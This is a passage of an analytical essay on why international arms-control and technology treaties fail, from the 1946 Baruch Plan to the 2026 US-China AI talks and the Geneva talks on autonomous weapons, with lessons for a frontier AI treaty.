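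After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy became official policy. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the Soviet Union supported it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that people took seriously schemes that would normally look naive or extreme. They attribute this to the bomb's spectacular power and to a sense that the old international order had broken down.

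In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led his board of advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied many of its ideas. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended.

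They proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could carry out only safer work, such as research with small reactors. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at a country's intentions. The authority would spread its plants among different countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have perhaps a year before it could use them to build an arsenal. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on this warning, and on openness and cooperation, instead of immediate punishment.

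President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN commission, but Baruch insisted on changing it first. On 14 June he told the delegates they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He demanded swift punishment for any country that broke the rules and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

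Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreign officials while the United States still had the only bombs, and it gave no date for American disarmament. Most UN members in 1946 sided with Washington, so giving up the veto meant letting America's friends vote on whether to punish the Soviet Union. Acheson thought the clause removing the veto was pointless as well as provocative, because punishing a great power would mean war regardless of how the Security Council voted.

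Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, enforcing the ban mainly through their own criminal laws. He refused to give up the veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build atomic weapons ten months earlier, and under Gromyko's plan the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

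Each government wanted the other to take the risk first, and events that summer made agreement harder. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, while the commission was in session. In August it passed a law that barred it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. It used its veto on the commission's reports in 1948, then tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

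### Whether any version could have passed

Some of the people who wrote the original plan blamed Baruch. Oppenheimer later said he gave up hope the day Truman appointed Baruch. They had reasons to blame him, since the Soviet Union had helped set up the commission and in 1947 offered to accept periodic international inspections, though not international ownership. Nobody offered Stalin the milder Acheson-Lilienthal version, without the penalties, so nobody can be certain he would have refused it.

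Most historians are more pessimistic. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt and Churchill had taken Bohr's advice. Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

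The pessimists have the better evidence. Even without Baruch's penalties, an authority with foreign staff would have run mines and factories inside Stalin's police state, and the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb. Baruch made refusal easier for the Soviet government to justify, but he probably didn't cause it.

According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decline in support for control to too much secrecy, political manoeuvring inside the United States and concerns about sovereignty, as well as to the rivalry. They think secrecy was particularly harmful because it prevented both proper discussion within governments and trust between them.

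The episode is important for AI because the proposal failed despite having support. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control, the leading power proposed it, and ten of the twelve governments on the commission voted for it. The public had also seen the bomb destroy two cities, which is much stronger evidence of danger than anyone has about frontier AI.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

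President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, not because it was concerned about safety, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

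This is how ideology can keep distrust going. An observer with a firm enough view of American motives will see hostility if Washington refuses to talk and fear if it offers to, and so will learn little from either action. American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese offers to cooperate. In this case the commentators were partly right, since more controls did follow.

The leaders met again in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another exchange by November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The AI agreement is seventh in the Chinese government's list of outcomes, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

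The American and Chinese texts are almost identical in substance, but they use different names for the technology. The White House fact sheet refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claims that both leaders agreed to use that term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. When reporters asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

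The two leaders seemed to differ more seriously in what they wanted. Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries must ensure that AI stays "always under human control". Both remarks appear in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The remarks are compatible if neither leader wants new limits and Xi meant only that each government should control its own systems, but Xi's words could also support a demand for binding rules.

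The incident channel avoids all the obstacles that stopped the Baruch Plan because it gives neither country an obvious advantage, needs no inspectors and creates no international authority, but it also places no limits on either country. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the channel's scope was still unclear after the Shenzhen meeting two months later.

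The competition intensified in November, shortly before the leaders met again. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, where they had been able to rent computing power. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The United States and nine partners had also signed their declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries shouldn't form exclusive blocs, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

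The chip controls show relative gains in practice. They cost American companies sales, and the government accepts that loss because it expects the controls to hurt China more. Washington also wants to keep better chips out of Chinese weapons. A government that already uses restrictions to hold back its rival will have trouble convincing that rival that a cap on AI training has a different purpose.

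Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate the first version but not the second.

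Neither government has published a text that would settle the question. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI in general to remain under human control. An earlier understanding between Xi and President Biden, in November 2024, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

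Bessent also insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Many people in Washington hold this view. If safety depends on staying ahead, any treaty that narrows the American lead makes the United States less safe, even if it makes the technology safer.

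### Opposition to international authority

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", according to the fuller text of his remarks in The Daily Jagran (2026). This position would rule out international regulation whatever its terms.

His administration had taken this position at the UN more than a year earlier. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He also described worries about existential risk as an ideological fixation that threatened progress. In the same week, however, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system, though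 he did not propose a treaty on AI itself.

It's hard to tell how much of this is principle, because a country's opinion of international authority may depend partly on whether it expects to control that authority. In 1946 the United States wanted a powerful international authority without a veto, while the Soviet Union defended national sovereignty. The United States could expect to win most UN votes then, but in the 2026 vote on the UN's AI panel it was almost alone.

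Relative power doesn't explain everything. Many of the international agreements and bodies that Trump's administration has decided to leave have little to do with China. A treaty that benefited the United States and China equally and had excellent verification might still fail in Washington if a UN agency ran it. It might do better as an agreement between the two presidents.

China's position appears to be the opposite, but it has not yet required Beijing to give anything up. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Supporting UN oversight earns China goodwill among developing countries and requires little of it until someone proposes sending foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. The Soviet Union also supported a worldwide ban on atomic weapons in 1946, but its objections began over who would enforce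 it.

### Enemies that signed arms treaties

The obvious objection to this explanation is that ideological enemies signed most of the important nuclear arms treaties. President Nixon signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in Moscow in May 1972, two weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships were using. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, uses the SALT agreements to argue that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake.

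Defenders of the explanation reply that these treaties came after two conditions had changed. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side could expect to win an arms race outright. Both sides also had satellites that could count missile silos, so they could check the 1972 agreements without sending anyone into the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what the satellites were counting.

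The history mostly supports this reply. The two countries signed the partial test ban of 1963 when the United States was still far ahead in missiles, so they did not need strict equality. The 1972 agreement also let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, which offset American advantages in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Congress still disliked the unequal numbers and passed an amendment urging equality in any future treaty. The negotiators seem to have needed a situation in which neither side thought it could gain a decisive advantage by staying out.

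Verification was not always essential to reaching an agreement either. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The United States had already given up its own programme, partly because it considered such weapons of little military use, so it risked less by trusting the Soviet Union. Few American officials would describe frontier AI as having little military use.

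The United States and China don't agree that they have reached parity in AI. Bessent said that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", while the Chinese commentators thought that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each side believes it is winning, or soon will be, each will see a treaty as a concession. Boudreaux and his colleagues expect no multilateral agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

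However, Hatz also reviews a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Parity could therefore make a treaty easier to sign but also make an accident more likely before anyone signs it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that stability could instead come from each power knowing that its rivals could sabotage its data centres if it tried to achieve AI dominance. The powers would then be vulnerable to one another even if their technology were unequal, but this would depend on governments detecting a dangerous project early and judging it correctly.

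Even parity and verification together don't guarantee that a treaty will last. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country to make up to 18 on-site inspections of the other a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. President Putin later offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, and Trump called for a new and better one.

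The expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades. The two countries still had roughly equal forces and knew how to inspect them, so hostility explains the failure better than technical obstacles do. Trump has also wanted China to join any new agreement. Beijing has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller, which is the usual objection of weaker countries to a freeze.

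### How far AI can be verified

The biggest AI data centres, like missile silos, are expensive and hard to move. They need thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can help to find them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check what happens inside. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the log matched the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock.

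The method could in principle check a limit on very large training runs, but it would require hardware, software and inspection rights that governments have not yet agreed on. The method would also become less useful over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in four years, and far more data centres could train it without attracting attention.

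The location of chips doesn't always show who is using them, because companies can rent them from abroad. Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate than they were for missiles, since the same model can help with both drug research and cyberattacks. The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers faced this problem with uranium and decided that only international ownership would solve it. Tolga Bilge's proposal for a single joint laboratory follows the same reasoning and would meet the same resistance from governments that don't want to give up control.

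Short warning time is another weakness of an AI treaty. The advisers in 1946 hoped that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to build its first arsenal. A frontier training run may take a few months, and someone can then copy the model in minutes. Inspectors would have to catch a violation during training, because they could not count the copies afterwards.

AI verification is therefore closest to working for large training runs in known data centres, and a treaty could start there. The SALT negotiators similarly limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing for years after they signed.

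## The explanation from officials and procedures

Two governments could both want a treaty and be able to check each other's compliance, yet still never conclude it. A president has to work through departments with their own missions. The draft treaty then needs the consent of legislators at home and usually of many other governments. According to this explanation, agreements often fail at one of these stages because the procedure lets a few people block what a large majority wants.

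The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, that a government's policy is often a bargain among officials who each see the problem from their own department's point of view. The head of a weapons laboratory, for example, will tend to notice how a test ban would affect weapons. George Tsebelis, also a political scientist, argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change when a decision needs the consent of more people, or of people who disagree more.

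A consensus rule is the extreme case. Suppose 128 states must all accept a proposal, and each has a 99% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that no state objects is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the same proposal would be almost certain to pass.

### Inertia and obstruction

A treaty can fail through inertia, when nobody who could advance it cares enough to spend time on it, or through obstruction, when somebody who could let it through chooses not to. A sponsor or a deadline may overcome inertia. Supporters have to persuade, compensate or bypass an obstructor.

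People often confuse evidence that officials blocked a treaty with evidence that few people cared about it. Between 1789 and 1990, the US Senate approved more than 1,500 treaties and rejected only 21, but another 85, about four times as many as it rejected, were withdrawn because the Senate had not acted on them. Some of the 85 probably interested no one, while others may have stalled because a committee chairman refused to hold a hearing. The Senate's totals do not separate the two. The best test for obstruction is whether a proposal advanced after a particular person left or changed his mind.

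### The test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980

The partial test ban of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal, and the superpowers carried out hundreds of them. In 1977 President Carter opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on a comprehensive ban. The Soviet Union soon gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, which it used for engineering projects. It also agreed in principle to tamper-resistant seismic stations on its territory and to inspections by request, though a country could refuse them. These concessions made verification, the main obstacle in the explanation from rivalry, less of a problem.

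Meanwhile, Carter, who had wanted a permanent test ban, cut the American proposal to five years and then to three during 1978. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, opposed a long ban. So did the Department of Energy, which owned the weapons laboratories, and the laboratories' directors. They argued that warhead materials age, and that without test explosions the country would gradually lose confidence that its weapons worked. They also feared that the Soviet Union could hide small tests and keep learning from them.

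Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory until 1979, thought this opposition was decisive. In mid-1978 he and Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, made their case to Carter in person. Agnew later told *Los Alamos Science*, the laboratory's magazine, that he had no doubt they had changed the president's mind, citing as evidence the many enemies they had made by doing so. People who lobby a president tend to overrate their influence, but the timing fits Agnew's account, because Carter settled on the three-year version after the meeting.

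Some experts disagreed with the directors. In August 1978 three physicists wrote to Carter that engineers could keep the stockpile reliable by inspecting and remanufacturing existing warheads. They were Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos; J. Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division; and Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb test device. They knew as much about warheads as Agnew did, but none of them was a sitting laboratory director. If Carter had signed a ban over the directors' objections, senators would have called the directors to testify against it.

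Other factors also held the treaty back. Carter gave priority to SALT II, a second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get it through the Senate. The Soviet Union demanded ten seismic stations on British territory, including remote dependencies, and Britain would accept only one. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the talks ended in November 1980 without a treaty. President Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume them.

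The officials' opposition is a clear example of obstruction by delay. They narrowed the treaty and slowed its progress until events abroad made agreement impossible. Nobody can know whether a determined president would have finished the treaty in 1978.

Their successors accepted a permanent ban. In 1992 Congress voted to suspend nuclear tests and to end them in 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that also funded a particle collider in his home state of Texas, and he signed the bill. President Clinton then promised the laboratories about $4.5 billion a year to study ageing warheads with computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments. He told the military that the United States would be ready to leave the treaty if it could no longer certify an essential weapon. The Joint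 Chiefs endorsed the ban on those terms. As in this case, an agency may give up part of its mission in return for a new, well-funded one.

### The Senate defeat of 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, blocked it for two years by refusing to hold hearings, though the delay looked like inertia. He wanted the Senate to first consider the Kyoto Protocol and changes to a missile defence treaty, both of which he opposed.

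In September 1999, Democratic senators threatened to disrupt other Senate business unless the treaty got a hearing. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, unexpectedly offered a vote within about two weeks, and the Democrats accepted. They did not know how thoroughly Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had already organised the opposition. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so 34 opponents can defeat one when all 100 senators vote, and Kyl had more than 34.

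When the Democrats realised they would lose, 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking Lott to postpone the vote. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few conservatives would not consent to change it. Many Republicans who had signed the letter were also unwilling to overrule their leader. The treaty needed 67 votes, but on 13 October it received only 48, with 51 senators voting against and one voting "present".

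A poll that June by a Democratic and a Republican firm had found that 82% of Americans favoured the treaty. Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics urged the Senate to approve it. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America said that no country could count on hiding a programme of nuclear tests from the planned monitoring network.

Opponents of the treaty also had expert support. Six former defence secretaries wrote that the treaty would weaken confidence in the American deterrent. The Central Intelligence Agency had recently concluded that it could not reliably identify very small Russian tests. The serving laboratory directors told senators that the simulation programme was promising but they couldn't guarantee it would work. A senator who thought American security depended on certainty had a reason to vote no, regardless of public opinion.

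The two-thirds rule can give a very small part of the country a veto. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators, enough to block a treaty. In the 2020 census, those states had 24.6 million of the 330.8 million people in the 50 states, or 7.4%. If each of their senators had won with barely half the vote, the voters who chose them would represent less than 4% of the country.

No actual vote comes close to that extreme, because the 17 states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho, and their senators seldom agree. The arithmetic also explains less about the 1999 vote than supporters of the treaty sometimes suggest, since a majority of the Senate, 51 senators, voted against it.

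### Forty-four named states

American approval alone would not have brought the test ban into force. Negotiators drafted the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. Several nuclear powers, including Britain, China and Russia, insisted that it not take effect until India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. The drafters therefore required ratification by the 44 states that had taken part in the conference's work and had nuclear reactors, which included all three.

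India objected that the list put pressure on it to join a treaty it had rejected, and blocked the text at the conference in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, but India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force because the list of 44 was still in the text.

If each of the 44 countries had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. But their decisions are connected. Pakistan watches India, India watches China, and China has shown no sign of ratifying before the United States. One ratification could therefore lead to several others, but each government also has an excuse to wait for its rival.

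Thirty years after the vote in New York, 178 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

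The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring stations detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, and no other country openly carried out a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025. Governments seem to have found it easier to stop testing than to promise never to test again.

### The Law of the Sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is better evidence for the procedural explanation than the test ban, because few experts and interest groups in the United States opposed the convention. The test ban divided security experts, so a sceptic could say that senators rejected it on the merits. Governments adopted the convention in 1982. It sets the limits of territorial waters, protects the passage of ships and created an international authority for mining the deep seabed.

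Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because he thought its mining rules were hostile to private companies. Other governments changed those rules in a second agreement in 1994, which Clinton signed, and he sent both agreements to the Senate. The navy wanted the convention because it protected the passage of warships. Oil and shipping companies wanted secure legal claims. By 2012 its supporters included the Joint Chiefs, the US Chamber of Commerce and every president since Reagan.

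The Senate has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Jesse Helms refused to hold hearings on it while he chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. After he left, the committee approved the convention by 19 votes to none in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007. Neither the Republican leader in 2004 nor the Democratic leader in 2007 brought it to the full Senate, probably because a determined minority could have used up a lot of the Senate's time on a treaty that few voters had heard of. In 2012, after new hearings, 34 Republican senators, exactly enough to block ratification, declared that they would vote no, and the convention's supporters gave up.

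Helms obstructed the same treaty that the leaders of 2004 and 2007 mostly declined to spend time on. In 2012, 34 senators obstructed it again. They said they did not want American companies to pay royalties to an international body for oil from the outer continental shelf, or foreign tribunals to decide disputes. They also said that the United States already enjoyed the convention's main benefits under customary international law.

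That last reason has some merit. Since 1983 the United States has accepted most of the convention's rules and claimed its own 200-mile economic zone without joining. In April 2025 Trump also ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. A minority can keep blocking a treaty most easily when staying out does little harm, and the United States has lost some influence over the rules, but not enough to make many senators regret it.

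### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest negotiation over AI is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then created a standing group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

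By 2021 most governments at the treaty's review conference wanted to start negotiating rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal got little support. The conference ended with a mandate for ten days of meetings in 2022.

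The campaigners and their allies also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted no and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, whose authority it had good reason to defend because it had a veto there.

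The Assembly has returned to the subject every year since, and the number of states in favour has hardly changed. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026 the First Committee approved another with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

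The wording of the resolutions partly explains these large majorities. The 2024 resolution passed with 166 votes but set up only informal consultations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), this was because a few states, notably the United States, had strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A government that did not want negotiations yet could vote for either text.

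The expert group meanwhile adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Governments that opposed a treaty had therefore let the group describe what an agreement might contain. The decision on whether to negotiate one fell to the review conference in November.

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The support from about 100 countries in Geneva can't be compared directly with the 163 votes in New York, because the convention has only 128 parties. At least 35 of the states that voted for the resolution therefore had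 no say in the conference's decision.

The conference agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years on the subject. Yeni Şafak reported that "negotiate" had been replaced with "develop", but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave the new word as "elaborate". Both are probably translations of the French verb *élaborer*.

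"Elaborate" isn't always a weak word at the UN. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. What matters more is the object of the verb. The parties have asked the expert group to do three things since 2021:

| Year of mandate | What the group was to produce | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Possible measures" | Unspecified |
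| 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | An instrument, within two years | Left open, with the group to recommend whether it should bind |

The 2023 wording comes from a United Nations (2025) document, which also requires the group to formulate the elements "by consensus". After the 2026 conference, Nakamitsu said the path to a binding agreement was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. The Swiss foreign ministry went further and called the result a mandate to begin drafting, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called the result a missed opportunity.

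The table shows slow progress. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021, and about 100 supported binding rules in 2026. The two counts may use slightly different tests, but support clearly grew a good deal. This support moved the discussion from possible measures to a possible treaty.

Reports from Geneva contain evidence of both inertia and obstruction. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. This is weak evidence of inertia, because the meeting's president had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and the parties still scheduled two sessions of the expert group and the review conference. The evidence of obstruction at the review conference is stronger. Russia delayed the conference with procedural demands and opposed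 the participation of observers, according to UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”*, which cites Euronews. Diplomats were not neglecting the issue, since they had been working on it for 13 years and were still working on it at night when the conference ended.

### Whether other rules would have passed these treaties

If procedures cause the failures, different procedures should have produced different results. The votes and declared positions allow a rough check of this. The table also includes the UN disability convention, which the Senate rejected in December 2012 even though its drafters had partly modelled it on American law.

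| Decision | Actual rule and result | Likely result under another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban in the Senate, 1999 | Two-thirds: failed, 48 to 51 | Simple majority: fails narrowly |
| Disability convention in the Senate, 2012 | Two-thirds: failed, 61 to 38 | Simple majority: passes |
| Law of the Sea in the Senate, 2012 | Two-thirds: 34 declared opponents, no vote | Simple majority: probably passes |
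| Test ban's entry into force | All 44 named states: not in force | Any 60 states: in force since the early 2000s, without the United States, China or India |
| Mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Consensus: dropped | Two-thirds of the parties: passes, with about 100 votes where 86 are enough |

The disability convention and the Law of the Sea are the strongest cases for the procedural explanation. A majority of senators voted for the disability convention and probably would have voted for the Law of the Sea, but the two-thirds rule stopped both. The test ban is a weaker case because it didn't win even a majority. But a simple-majority rule would have left Clinton two or three votes short instead of 19, and he might have been able to bargain for those votes or could have waited for the next election.

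A president who badly wanted an AI agreement would not necessarily need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress approved the 1972 agreement limiting Soviet and American missile launchers by a majority vote in each house, and presidents conclude many other agreements on their own authority. However, senators object when a president uses these methods for a major commitment, and a later president can find it easier to withdraw from the resulting agreement.

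Different rules could make it easier to adopt a treaty, but they would do much less to change the position of a great power that doesn't want one. If 60 ratifications had been enough for the nuclear test ban, as they were for the Law of the Sea convention, the ban would have taken legal effect more than 20 years ago without binding the United States or China. If a two-thirds vote had been enough in Geneva, negotiations on autonomous weapons would have started over the objections of three countries that build them, but those countries could have stayed away or refused to ratify the result. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that willing governments could write a treaty elsewhere, as they had on landmines.

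The General Assembly provides a direct test because every state there has one vote. In December 2025 it voted 167 to 5 to adopt a resolution that did little more than arrange informal discussions on military AI. The United States, Russia and Israel all voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution, under the same voting rule but a different president. In explaining its change of position, it warned of starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

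The governments that benefit from the rules also helped write them. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list of 44 because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. The list made India's ratification a legal condition for the treaty to take effect. If the drafters had insisted on 60 ratifications instead, some nuclear powers might never have signed. Likewise, military powers take part in the Geneva talks partly because nobody there can outvote them.

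Procedural rules, then, were mostly not the reason great powers refused treaties. The procedural explanation works better for treaties that a government's leaders already favour, such as the Law of the Sea. It also explains delays, which can matter as much as a defeat. Carter's talks ran out of time while officials argued, and autonomous weapons reached the battlefield while diplomats debated wording.

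People drafting a frontier AI treaty would have to decide whether it could enter into force without the United States and China. Requiring both to ratify first would reassure each that it would not be bound without the other, but it would also let either one block the treaty for everyone else. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect quickly but not cover most of the leading developers. The drafters could let it take effect early for states ready to join and delay its most expensive limits until both powers had joined.

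The bureaucratic part of the explanation may also apply differently to AI. Officials can resist rules or push for them, and Britain's AI Security Institute pushed for them with its warning in 2026. In 1978, the people who knew most about American warheads worked in government-owned laboratories, so a later president could win them over with a new budget. But most people who know how to build frontier AI work for private companies, which have their own investors and their own access to legislators.

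## The explanation from organised interests at home

A company that expects a treaty to restrict its products can hire people to fight it full time. The people the treaty would protect are far more numerous, but most have other worries and none can change the outcome alone. According to this explanation, governments refuse treaties because of this imbalance.

### Why large groups organise badly

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He found the same free-rider problem among citizens that Barrett later studied among states.

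A hypothetical safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $2 billion and be worth $100 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $20 billion in total, twice the $10 billion the companies would lose. Either side could run a $50 million campaign that shifts the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. That shift is worth $200 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

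The shift is worth $2 billion to the public, 40 times the cost of the campaign. But a citizen who gives $20 funds only one 2.5-millionth of the campaign, so her expected return is about 0.0004 cents. If she considers only her own gain, she will keep the $20, since she gets the $100 if the rule passes whether or not she contributed.

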